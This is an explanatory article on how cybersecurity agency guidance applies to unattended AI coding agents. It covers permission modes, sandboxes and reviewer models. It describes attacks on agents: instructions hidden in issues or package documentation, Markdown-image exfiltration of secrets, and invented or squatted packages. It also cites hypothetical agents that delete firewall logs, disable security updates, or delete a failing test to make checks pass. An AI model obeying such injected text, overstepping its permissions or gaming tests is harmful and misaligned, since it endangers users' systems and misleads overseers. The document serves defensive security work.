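# Cybersecurity agency guidance and autonomous coding agents

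## From code suggestions to unattended coding agents

AI coding tools write or change software using a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and code. A coding assistant suggests or writes code, which a person then reads, accepts and runs. A coding agent carries out a software task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, an editor and a web connection. Government cybersecurity agencies first wrote about these products when assistants were the common kind. The French and German agencies' joint recommendations of 2024, for example, are titled "AI Coding Assistants". Vendors have since released agents that work through a task with nobody watching. Flaws in the finished code are still a concern, and a newer one is what the tool does to machines, accounts and other people's software while it works.

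Agency guidance is advice from a national cybersecurity or standards body, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States or the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain. Its readers are mostly the security officers, software managers and developers who set the rules in companies and ministries. The advice is not binding, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. It gains force indirectly, when a statute, contract or procurement rule refers to it, or when a court or insurer asks after a breach what a careful organisation would have done. Some of these bodies also have formal powers. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but it publishes these separately and labels them as directives. The British government's *AI Insights*, a guide to coding assistants updated in December 2025, comes from central government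 rather than a cybersecurity agency, but it is also advisory. It is mainly for developers in government departments, though private organisations may use it, and there is no penalty for ignoring its many uses of "should" and "must".

### How a coding assistant works

GitHub introduced Copilot on 29 June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer" that draws on the code a developer is working on to suggest whole lines or entire functions (GitHub, 2021). Visual Studio Magazine (2021) likened it to IntelliSense, Microsoft's long-standing autocomplete. Copilot has a similar place in a developer's work but can suggest more code at a time. Earlier completion systems mostly filled in function names, according to *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for borders and policing.

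The editor sends the code around the cursor to the model. The model returns a likely continuation, which the editor displays as a proposal. The developer reads it and accepts, changes or ignores it. Accepting it only adds text to a file, and the code doesn't run until the developer runs the program or its tests. Later assistants added a chat window and could take in a whole project, which made the suggestions longer and better. The developer still decided what went into the file and when to run it.

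A tired developer may accept code without reading it, and review then offers little protection. Still, a bad suggestion does nothing until the developer accepts it. *AI Insights* therefore advises that developers should commit only changes they understand, and it holds them solely responsible for those changes. It also warns that, even before a suggestion is accepted, an assistant may send everything open in the workspace to the vendor's servers, including any passwords or keys.

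### The agent loop

An agent usually works in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. It also handles the project's dependencies, which are software packages written by other people that the project downloads and runs.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the text file that introduces a project. The harness, which is the program surrounding the model, combines this request with other information into a longer prompt. It adds the definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent is allowed to do and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder.

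The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool call is the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next call might be an edit, a web search or another command. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and Bolin notes that one turn of the conversation can contain hundreds of calls. If the prompt grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

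The model can act on the machine only by emitting requests that other software carries out. Permission checks belong between the request and its execution, where the harness can refuse a command or ask a person before running it.

The return path is harder to guard because whatever a tool call returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Labels record where each piece came from, and OpenAI ranks some kinds of message above others, but the model processes everything as one sequence. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The plainest example in OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit software security foundation, is an attacker who hides instructions in an issue (an entry in a repository's list of bugs and requests) and waits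 for a developer to tell an agent to fix it.

Vendors want coding agents to obey some of the text in a repository, so a rule against obeying any of it would not work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes AGENTS.md, a file in which a project's maintainers tell the agent how to navigate the codebase and which tests to run. The system message OpenAI published with the product instructed the agent to follow these files and run every check they list, unless the user directly said otherwise. An agent must therefore treat some of the project's text as instructions and the rest as data, even though the model receives both as text.

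Agents can get more tools from an MCP server, a connector that supplies tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Codex's limits on shell commands do not apply to these tools. Bolin points out that each MCP server has to enforce its own limits.

### Permission settings

Sandboxes and approval settings restrain an agent in separate ways. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. An approval setting determines when the agent must stop and ask. Security writers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must approve an action before it happens. An agent with a sandbox but no approvals can act without asking, within the sandbox's limits. If it has approvals but no sandbox, safety depends on the attention of the person approving its actions.

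Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the manual page for its agent Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* each describe a range of settings. The settings do not match exactly but correspond closely enough to compare.

| Degree of freedom | Claude Code: what runs without asking a person | Codex: what runs without asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves nearly everything | Manual mode: reading files | Read-only sandbox: reading files |
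| Edits go through, riskier actions wait | Accept-edits mode: edits and common file commands in the working folder | "Untrusted" approval policy: edits and known-safe read commands |
| Commands run inside a boundary | Manual mode with the sandbox on auto-allow: commands that stay in the sandbox | Auto preset: edits and commands in the workspace, with no network |
| A second model reviews | Auto mode: whatever the reviewing model does not block | Auto-review: everything in the sandbox, plus exits from it that the reviewer approves |
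| Fixed limits and no questions | "Don't ask" mode: tools on an allow list | Approvals off, sandbox on: whatever the sandbox permits |
| No routine checks | Bypass mode: nearly everything | Full access: everything |

An allow list, which appears in the fifth row, names the only commands, addresses, packages or tools that an agent may use.

The fourth row is the newest and differs most from what came before. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called the classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic says it blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unrecognised infrastructure or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. It also blocks some actions by default, such as downloading a script and running it at once. OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job and checks only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, such as a request to leave the sandbox.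 OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so a Codex session under auto-review keeps its sandbox. Anthropic does not list isolation as a requirement for auto mode and recommends a sandbox or container only as an additional defence. It also warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

These manuals describe what the settings should do, so they are good evidence of what vendors expect from users but not of how well a classifier catches a hostile command. Those expectations are clearly moving toward less human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes auto mode as a research preview that developers had to switch on with a special flag. In the late-2026 version of the manual, it is the default starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, though administrators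 can turn it off. If a developer installs the tool and changes nothing, a second model instead of a person now checks most actions.

An unattended run is a stretch of agent work in which no person approves or watches the individual actions. An auto-mode session becomes unattended when the developer stops watching. A scripted run, which another program starts, has no one available to approve actions from the beginning. Anthropic keeps Manual mode as the default for scripted runs, and the software rejects any call that would need approval. The operator has to decide in advance what to permit, by writing an allow list, choosing auto mode or bypassing the checks. Anthropic requires operators who bypass the checks to run the agent in a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure. OpenAI cautions that if an agent runs inside a container with full access, a malicious project can still steal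 whatever the container holds, including the agent's own credentials.

It is unclear how many people use the loose settings. OWASP writes that "many developers" let their agents proceed without confirmation and with the developer's full permissions, but it gives no figure.

### The products, 2021 to 2026

For nearly four years after Copilot's preview, GitHub and its rivals mainly sold better suggestions. The main agents then arrived within about three months of each other. Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February 2025 in a post reproduced by TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI releases. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes it as a limited research preview that could edit files, run tests and push code to GitHub while "keeping you in the loop at every step". In April, OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs in a developer's own terminal. On 16 May it added a cloud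 version that carries out each task in a separate container on OpenAI's machines, typically in one to 30 minutes. The name causes some confusion because "Codex" was also the model behind the original Copilot, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) explains.

GitHub followed on 19 May with a public preview of the Copilot coding agent (GitHub, 2025). Users assign it an issue as they would to a colleague, and it works in the background. By 25 September every paying Copilot subscriber could use it, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025). GitHub has since renamed it Copilot cloud agent, and the mid-2026 version of *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists research, planning and resolving conflicting changes among its tasks. Vibe coding also came with agents. It means making software by describing it in plain language to an AI tool, often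 with little reading of the code.

The safeguards also changed during these months. The cloud version of Codex launched without internet access while it worked, but eighteen days later OpenAI let users turn access on. OpenAI's announcement also called it essential that users review all agent-written code "before integration and execution". That phrase fits an assistant better than an agent, because Codex runs its own code to test it. Users can only review the code before it runs somewhere else.

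### An overnight run

Suppose a company keeps its billing software in a repository, and an open issue reports that the program rejects dates in a certain format. A developer assigns the issue to an agent at the end of the day and goes home.

The agent starts a virtual machine and copies the repository onto it. It reads the issue and the comments below it, one of which contains text a support worker pasted from a customer's email. It installs a date-handling package that the project has not used before. It changes the code, runs the tests, corrects a mistake and runs them again. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone should review before it becomes part of the main code. A pull request can set off the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases the software and usually holds credentials of its own. In the morning the developer finds a description,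 a list of changed lines and a request for review.

A code-suggestion assistant could have read the same issue and suggested the same repair, but it could not have installed the package, run the tests or opened the pull request. The overnight agent does all three before anyone looks at its work. With the assistant, a hidden instruction in the customer's email could have corrupted only the suggestion.

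The case is invented, but it follows the procedure GitHub described when it launched its agent in May 2025. That version could push only to branches (separate lines of work) that it had created, and it could reach only a short list of internet addresses. The developer who assigned the task could not approve the result, and the build pipeline did not run without a person's consent. Codex's cloud version would handle the package differently. OpenAI says that, by default, a setup phase downloads the dependencies the user has specified, the system removes any stored secrets, and the agent then works offline. It could not fetch a new date package at midnight unless someone had enabled internet access beforehand.

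## Agency guidance on AI-written code and the workflow it assumes

The agencies that first wrote about AI coding tools addressed most of their early advice to a developer who reads each suggestion, so it works only when someone is there to follow it. They did not have anything like an unattended overnight run in mind. Some of the controls they recommended, such as a sandbox or a list of permitted packages, don't depend on a person reading the code, and these carry over to agents much better.

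### A developer choosing among suggestions

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its German counterpart, the BSI, released joint recommendations on 4 October 2024. In its announcement, ANSSI (2024) said that coding assistants were already in wide use and would become indispensable. The two agencies therefore wrote for organisations that would use the tools anyway. They advised managers to offer staff an approved product, because developers without one tend to use private accounts that nobody controls.

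BSI and ANSSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) opens by describing how people use the tools. A user types what the code should do or supplies a commented skeleton. The model returns source code, often in several versions with the most likely one first, and the user picks one and adds it to the project. The agencies list other uses, including debugging, writing tests, explaining unfamiliar code and translating old languages such as Cobol. In all of them, the tool produces text and a developer decides what to do with it. The tool receives whatever is in the prompt, so the first risk the agencies list is that confidential code or passwords leak to the vendor.

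BSI and ANSSI did note in 2024 that assistants had limited success at resolving issues in large, real codebases, which is the kind of job an agent now takes on. They cited SWE-bench, a test made from GitHub issues. The date-format bug in the overnight run is a task of this kind. The agencies treated the limited success as a limit of the tools, which may be why they gave no advice about a tool that takes an issue and returns a finished change.

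The agencies' main safeguard is having developers read the generated code. The instruction to check and "reproduce" it appears almost word for word in the summary, the passages on invented packages and hidden instructions, and the closing list for developers. "Reproduce" is probably a loose translation, since the chapter on code quality uses "reviewed and understood" instead.

The agencies had good reason to insist on it. They cited a Purdue University study in which a model answered programming questions wrongly half the time. A New York University study found security flaws in about 40% of the programs that assistants generated. About 39% of the top-ranked suggestions were insecure, and inexperienced users often trust those. Old code in the training data is part of the cause. For example, models still proposed protecting passwords with MD5 or a single round of SHA-256, although both let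 an attacker test guesses very quickly. The studies date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

BSI and ANSSI also recognized that human review of code can fail. They described automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's fluent output, and cited surveys in which developers considered the tools secure and some bypassed company rules to use them. They added that people who rely on assistants for years may lose the skill to review code. If developers write faster, review teams also have more code to check, so the agencies told managers to expand those teams or raise their productivity to keep pace.

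That last piece of advice matters more for agents than for the assistants it was written about. A developer has to be at the desk to use an assistant, while an agent can produce changes all night. A company that follows the rule on reading can merge agent-written code only as fast as its people can understand it, so it loses some of the agent's speed. To keep all of that speed, it would have to let people approve code without properly reading it.

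Some of the agencies' secondary measures avoid this limit because they apply to finished code, whoever wrote it. The agencies suggested automatic function tests, vulnerability scanners and chatbots that criticise generated code ("source code critics"). They also suggested marking AI-generated blocks and recording which tool produced them, so that auditors and testers would know where to look. A company can keep all of these measures when it moves from assistants to agents.

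### Invented packages and hidden instructions

In their joint text, the French and German agencies showed the most foresight about attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the outside components and tools that go into a program. They described two ways attackers could get into an organisation, both of which later became central to the security of agents.

One risk is package confusion. A model sometimes writes code that imports a nonexistent package because the name resembles others in its training data. An attacker who notices that models produce this name can register it on a public package site and upload malicious code. A developer who then accepts the model's suggestion and installs the package brings that code into the project. BSI and ANSSI cited an experiment by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues in which 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. The samples contained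 2.23 million package references, of which about 440,000 (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. The share varied greatly with the model, its settings and the programming language, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

The agencies proposed several defences against malicious libraries. Developers should check whether an unfamiliar library is plausible by looking at when it first appeared, how many people use it and how active its repository is. Companies that already have rules on permitted packages could turn them into an allow list. A sandbox around the development environment would limit the damage from malicious code such as ransomware. A software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a program's components, would show afterwards whether the program included the malicious library.

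The plausibility check requires a person to pause before installing a package, and an agent that fetches its own packages won't pause unless its operator builds that step in. The allow list and the sandbox work without supervision. BSI and ANSSI present both as options alongside staff awareness and careful reading, but they would have to take priority in an unattended run.

The other route is indirect prompt injection. In the agencies' example, an attacker writes instructions into a software package's documentation. The editor adds this documentation to the prompt, possibly without showing the developer, and the attacker's text leads the model to suggest a malicious command or malicious code. The example ends with the suggestion, which a developer would still have to run.

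Another attack the agencies describe works without the user accepting anything. An injected instruction can make an assistant output an image in Markdown, a simple formatting language that chat windows turn into pictures and links. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains a secret that the model found in the prompt. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends the secret to that server. The agencies took this example from security researcher Johann Rehberger's work on GitHub Copilot's chat function, published in June 2024.

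Reading the generated code does not help against this, since the data leaves while the developer is still looking at the answer. BSI and ANSSI therefore held vendors mainly responsible and suggested that products display images only from trusted sources. They asked makers of editors to state clearly what can enter the prompt and to let users exclude certain folders. They advised users to keep keys out of the prompt where possible and to ask their vendor what protection it has built. The advice to ask the vendor is weak, because a customer can seldom verify the answer. The restriction on images is much stronger because, like a network allow list for an agent, it makes the software refuse connections to untrusted sources whatever the model has read.

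BSI and ANSSI never used the term "AI agent", but they described something close to it in a short passage on extensions. They noted that users could often give an assistant extensions that "take actions on behalf of programmers", and that these deserve attention, especially when they can reach internal resources such as logs and mail. They advised organisations to limit the use of these extensions, audit them, and consider how they might affect development machines, production systems and build pipelines.

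The passage appeared less than five months before Anthropic's preview of Claude Code. To their credit, the agencies had identified the power to act and the systems most exposed to it. But the passage is only a few lines long, and it gives no advice on which actions should need approval, whose credentials an extension should use or what should happen when the programmer is away. A security officer could have used it to justify examining an early agent, but not to decide how to run one.

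### Protecting the main branch and the secrets

*AI Insights*, the British government's guide for its own developers, is more recent than the Franco-German text but describes an earlier generation of tools. It covers two functions, code completion and chat. The government compares assistants to IntelliSense and to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It tells developers to treat the assistant as a colleague who knows programming languages perfectly but lacks experience and cannot see the whole system.

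The guide's examples are from the same period. It describes Copilot as running on the original Codex model, uses GPT-4 to represent large general models, and takes its adoption figures from a 2023 survey. The government updated the page on 18 December 2025, twelve weeks after GitHub opened its coding agent to every paying subscriber, but left the product descriptions out of date.

Even so, some of its advice suits agents well, mostly where it concerns the repository instead of the assistant. The government asks teams to combine human peer review with branch protection on the main branch, from which a team builds its releases. Branch protection is a repository setting that blocks any change to a branch until the change meets set conditions, such as another person's approval. It applies no matter who or what wrote the change, so a pull request that an agent opened overnight would wait until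 a reviewer approved it in the morning.

The government also asks for small, specific commits (saved sets of changes) so that reviewers can follow them without overload. This matters for agents because they can rewrite dozens of files in one run, and peer review does little good if reviewers can't understand the change. A team can include a size limit in its standing instructions to the agent.

Branch protection covers the code that gets merged but not the work done before the merge. The government's guide unintentionally illustrates this gap. It correctly argues that AI-written code is easier to control than AI-written prose because developers can test it, but an agent that tests its own code has to run it before the review.

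Secrets are passwords, keys and other values that give access to a system. The government says that developers should never handle production secrets or sensitive production data in a development environment, and that organisations should strictly separate and audit access to them. Its stated reason is that they might be uploaded to the vendor. With an agent, the same separation prevents more kinds of harm, because an agent with a command line can search files that no one has opened and can use a key as well as leak it. Keeping the production key off the machine prevents the agent from doing either.

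An agent needs some credentials, if only to push its branch, so a team cannot keep every secret from it. The guide's rule covers the dangerous ones but does not specify how narrow the agent's own access should be.

The government considers whether a coding assistant is acceptable to depend largely on the environment where it is used. The tool adds little risk for a team with protected branches, separate production systems, staged releases and good tests, but the risk may be unacceptable if the team develops, maintains and deploys a service from one environment. This reasoning is sound and applies even more strongly to agents. A team's workflow is also a better basis for the decision than the product's brand, although the government also tells developers to use only trusted vendors and avoid unvetted editor plug-ins.

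The guide covers package risks more narrowly than the Franco-German text. It warns that a model may invent a dependency's version number and that an attacker could then supply a malicious version. It advises developers to compare version requirements with trusted sources. Public package sites normally let only a package's owner publish new versions under its name, so this attack is harder than registering an unclaimed name. The guide does not cover indirect prompt injection.

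The government tells developers to read the changelog, the list of changes in each new version, and to look for changes in privileges. This was almost a formality for autocomplete plug-ins, but it matters more with agents. As the new default in Claude Code shows, an organisation that does not follow product changes can lose a human approval step without deciding to.

### The British agency and machine review

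Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, addressed vibe coding on 24 March 2026 and relied much less on a person reading the code. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke that day at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event in San Francisco. At the same time, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, published a blog post called "Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that a company rents from a vendor and uses over the internet.

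The best-known claim from that day is that AI-generated code presents an "intolerable" risk for many organisations. Computer Weekly and ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* both attribute it to the blog post, not to Horne's speech. The post describes the risk as intolerable at present, but also says the technology offers "glimpses of a new paradigm". Headlines that reported only a warning against vibe coding left out this more positive view.

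The other half begins with the poor state of hand-written software. According to NCSC research reported by ITPro, the number of defects per line of code has stayed roughly constant, while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. At that rate, both the code and its defects grow by about 22% a year. Attackers often exploit unknown flaws before organisations can install a fix.

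Horne concluded that an upheaval in how people make software could be an opportunity. AI tools that write fewer defects per line would slow the growth in defects, while tools that are no better than people but much faster would accelerate it. He therefore demanded that the developers of these tools train them from the start not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. According to the account of his speech in Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, he also acknowledged that software produced without human review could spread vulnerabilities.

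According to The Record's summary, Chismon argued that companies may soon find it cheap enough to build "bespoke enough" programs themselves instead of renting them. A company that does so takes over the maintenance and security work that its vendor used to do. The danger he described is therefore a fragile program in daily use, with flaws that nobody in the company can repair. This is separate from the risk of what the tool does to the developer's machine while writing the program.

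Infosecurity Magazine lists six recommendations from the post. AI tools should produce secure code by default. Organisations should demand proof of where a model comes from, to guard against hidden backdoors. They should use AI to review all code, including code written by people. Fixed, rule-based controls should limit what a program can do even after an attacker has compromised it. Hosting platforms should isolate bad code whatever its origin. AI should take over neglected chores such as documentation, tests, threat modelling and fuzzing (feeding a program random input to make it fail).

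No item on this list requires a developer to read or understand the code. That is a considerable change from 2024, when BSI and ANSSI mentioned AI critics as one possible aid to a human reviewer. It is also more realistic about vibe coding, whose users often read little of the code. But a reviewing model can make mistakes, and it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. The fourth and fifth recommendations therefore matter most, since a rule that blocks a connection works the same way every time and persuasion cannot change it.

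Those rules apply to the finished program when it runs on a server. An operator could impose similar rules on a coding agent while it works. The reasoning would be the same, since both rest on the assumption that code or an agent will sometimes misbehave, so what it can reach should be limited. The post's list does not extend the rules to agents, and one of Chismon's examples points to a difficulty in doing so. He suggested that AI could maintain the allow list of web addresses that an application may contact. This would save developers a tedious task, but a tool that can edit the list can also add an attacker's address to it. If an agent reads text from strangers, someone else should have to approve changes to the list.

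The NCSC used a blog post and a speech to set a direction for the industry, but did not give managers settings to copy. Chismon did want organisations to start on some of the controls immediately, and mentioned hardening old but critical applications that no longer receive updates.

### Vibe coding as a conversation

Seven months later, on 26 October 2026, the Canadian government's cyber agency published guidance that again focused on the human user. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), numbered ITSM.60.043, came out twenty months after the preview of Claude Code. It is for anyone who uses or supervises vibe coding in an organisation, including people responsible for system architecture, compliance and data security.

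The Centre defines an AI tool as software that "processes data, interacts with its environment and takes actions to achieve defined goals", and names ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude as examples. This definition would cover a coding agent, but the Centre then describes a workflow suited to a chat assistant, in which users give instructions, look at the output, provide feedback and decide whether to approve the tool's suggestions. The Centre calls this "a hands-on cooperative process between the user and the AI agent", and uses "tool" and "agent" interchangeably.

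Its main example is a request for a dashboard that shows a team's tasks on a weekly timeline. The AI generates the code, the user finds errors and refines the prompt, and they may repeat this several times before the program is ready. The Centre distinguishes one-shot prompts, which describe the whole application at once, from multi-shot prompts, which build it in stages with a check after each. (Researchers normally use "one-shot" for a prompt that contains one worked example.) The Centre recommends building in stages for tasks that need more planning and validation.

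A coding agent also works in stages, but the user may see only the last one, and the Centre's checks would then happen only once. A team could restore the earlier checks by dividing the job into smaller tasks and stopping the agent after each, but it would lose much of the convenience that made the agent attractive.

The same difficulty affects the Centre's advice on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. The Centre considers this a security risk because a user may overlook a flaw when the tool agrees with them. It advises asking questions that do not reveal a preferred answer, which helps in a conversation but does little when nobody is questioning the agent. In an unattended run, a more dangerous kind of agreeableness is following instructions that someone has hidden in the material the agent reads.

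Another tension is that the person who approves the AI's suggestions may be unable to judge them. The Centre says that vibe coding lets people with limited programming experience build projects, but that secure, production-ready code still requires technical expertise. BSI and ANSSI avoided this problem by limiting their advice to professional development. The Centre instead recommends a sliding scale in which review, testing and approval increase with the risk of the code. A prototype without sensitive data, for example, needs less oversight than a login system or a program for critical infrastructure.

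This scale is sensible for assistants, whose effects come mainly through the code, but it can give the wrong answer for agents. For example, a developer might ask an agent to build a harmless lunch-menu page on a laptop that also holds the keys to the company's customer database. The code carries almost no risk, but producing it may carry a great deal, because the agent can read files and install packages on that laptop. An assessment for agents therefore has to consider what the agent can access as well as what it is making.

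The guide then covers supply chain integrity, information leaks, malware in libraries, common attacks and best practices. Its description of the workflow leads readers to expect to be present throughout, although vendors at the time were promising that users could leave their products to work unattended.

### The four texts compared

Agencies have also written about agents as a separate subject. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for example, posted its *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) in July, three months before its guide to vibe coding. NIST, the American standards institute, has addressed agents in its work on secure software development. A security officer who looks only for advice on AI coding may miss both.

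The table lists selected government texts on AI-written code. Its NCSC entries refer to the six recommendations in the blog post, and its Canadian entries refer to the guide's description of how vibe coding works.

| Document | Date | Assumed human role | Command execution | Package installation | Untrusted content | Unattended pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI and ANSSI | 4 October 2024 | A developer picks a suggestion and checks it | In part: malicious suggested commands, and extensions that act for programmers | Yes: invented packages, allow lists, sandboxes | Yes: indirect prompt injection | No |
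| *AI Insights* | Updated 18 December 2025 | A developer understands each change and a peer reviews each merge | No | In part: invented version numbers | No | No, though its rule on peer review would apply |
| NCSC blog post, from Infosecurity Magazine | 24 March 2026 | Organisations have AI review all code | Only as limits on the finished program | No | No | No |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 26 October 2026 | A user prompts, reviews and approves throughout | Only in the definition of an AI tool | Not in the workflow; a later section covers malware in libraries | Not in the workflow | Not in the workflow, which requires human approval |

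## Agency guidance on AI agents and what it says about software development

The main joint government text on AI agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, and five partners published on 1 May 2026. The partners come from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: ASD's ACSC in Australia, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Britain's NCSC, and CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States. Much of the advice suits coding agents, but the agencies wrote it with other kinds of agent in mind, so software teams have to work out how to apply it.

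The agencies define an agentic system as one that relies on an AI model to interpret its surroundings, make decisions and act. Such a system also has tools, outside data sources, memory and some way of planning, and it works without continuous human supervision. A coding agent running overnight meets this definition, so the guide covers it even though the term "coding agent" does not appear in the text.

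### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

The agencies' strictest limit, set in the introduction, is that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also ask managers to consider whether a repetitive process needs an agent, because simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

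The guidance gives no test for what counts as low risk, though one would help with software work. The date-format repair in the overnight run looks harmless, but to make it the agent has to install a package, run code and hold a credential. A stolen credential could harm the company far more than a faulty repair.

In a later passage on human approval, the agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Under this scheme, editing a file on a separate branch is low risk because the repository keeps the earlier version, while sending data to an outside server is high risk because the data can't be retrieved. A team can sort a coding agent's actions this way without first deciding whether software development as a whole is risky.

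The agencies also want designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself. This is difficult with a command line because the same tool can print a README, delete a folder or upload a file, depending on the command the model writes. Removing the tool would also remove its useful functions, so the team has to set the limit in the environment where the commands run.

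Other parts of the guide are hard to reconcile with the rule. The agencies recommend special credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, but an agent that did only low-risk work would rarely need either. In their conclusion, they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones may follow. They probably mean the rule as a starting position until security practices and standards mature. A company that already uses coding agents on important software is past that stage and will find the high-stakes controls more useful than the rule.

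### The five groups of risk

The agencies begin with privilege risks, giving the example of an organisation that grants a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without access gets a program with access to act for them. A coding agent that runs with all of its developer's permissions can be abused in the same way. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs.

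The second group covers poor design and configuration. The example is an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. It checks a component's permissions at startup and reuses the result, so an attacker who later takes over the component can use functions that should require a fresh check. Weak separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also warn that incomplete or outdated allow lists can leave an agent with commands it should not have.

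Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its operators did not intend. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to files on every company device. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether this user may request it. An agent may also meet its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. One told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. A coding agent told to make all the tests pass could similarly delete the test that fails.

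Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small fault can make agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and one agent may then treat another's invented output as fact. The agencies warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Both warnings apply to the MCP servers that many coding agents use. The guide does not mention MCP, but its advice to keep a registry of trusted components and write tool descriptions in a standard, neutral format would suit these servers.

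The last group is about accountability. When several agents together approve a wrong payment, it may be hard to tell which one caused the error. Logs can be so long and repetitive that important events are easy to miss. A repository partly helps software teams because it records every committed change, but it does not record the commands an agent ran before the commit or the files it read. Teams need separate logs for those.

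Britain's NCSC also released a shorter summary of the guide. In the summary, the agency warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Anyone supervising a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn faces the same difficulty.

### Advice for builders and operators

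The agencies divide their recommendations into four stages and name the intended readers of each.

| Stage | Main readers | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers of agents | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; build in points where a person can interrupt or approve |
| Development | Developers and vendors of agents | Test with hostile inputs; make it possible to return to a known good version; limit tools to approved versions |
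| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Expand access in phases; isolate agents; make them stop and ask when a situation is uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Require approval for costly or irreversible actions; issue credentials only when needed; monitor continuously |

The agencies use "developer" to mean someone who builds agents, which is misleading for software teams. A programmer who uses a finished coding agent is closer to an operator, and cannot retrain its model or redesign its identity system. Programmers in this position can follow the advice on deployment and operation directly, and use the rest as a list of questions for the vendor.

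Human approval is the most important control for unattended work. ASD's ACSC and its partners want people to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, including system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (sending traffic out of a network). A coding agent produces outgoing traffic whenever it downloads a package or searches the web, so an overnight run would stop within minutes if a person had to approve every connection. It is more practical to approve a short list of destinations in advance and block the rest. This fits the agencies' requirement that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when human approval is needed.

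The guide partly supports having a second model review the first. The agencies suggest that a secondary agent check new tasks against policy before they run. For moderate-stakes actions they accept approval by several agents, and for high-stakes actions they want a person to approve as well. On this reading, Claude Code's auto mode would be acceptable for moderate-stakes actions but not enough for a high-stakes one such as changing a live database.

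### Software in the body and the appendix

The text comes closest to discussing coding in its list of risks from third-party components. One risk is tools and agents "dynamically loading new packages", which exposes them to untrusted code. Another is squatting, where an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. Squatting closely resembles the attack using invented package names that BSI and ANSSI described in 2024.

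The agencies recommend verifying that outside components come from trusted sources before including them "in agentic AI systems". This wording fits the agent's own components better than those of the program it is writing, and the guide leaves readers to decide whether the rule covers both. In the overnight run, the date-handling package becomes part of the billing software, so the rule, read literally, may not apply to it. Checking the package would still be prudent, because its code runs on the agent's machine during the tests.

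The other references to code are briefer. The agencies mention that an attacker could use an agent to run malicious scripts. They also advise evaluators to test agents with and without the ability to execute code, since that ability changes what an agent can do. The guide has no example involving a code repository, pull request or build pipeline.

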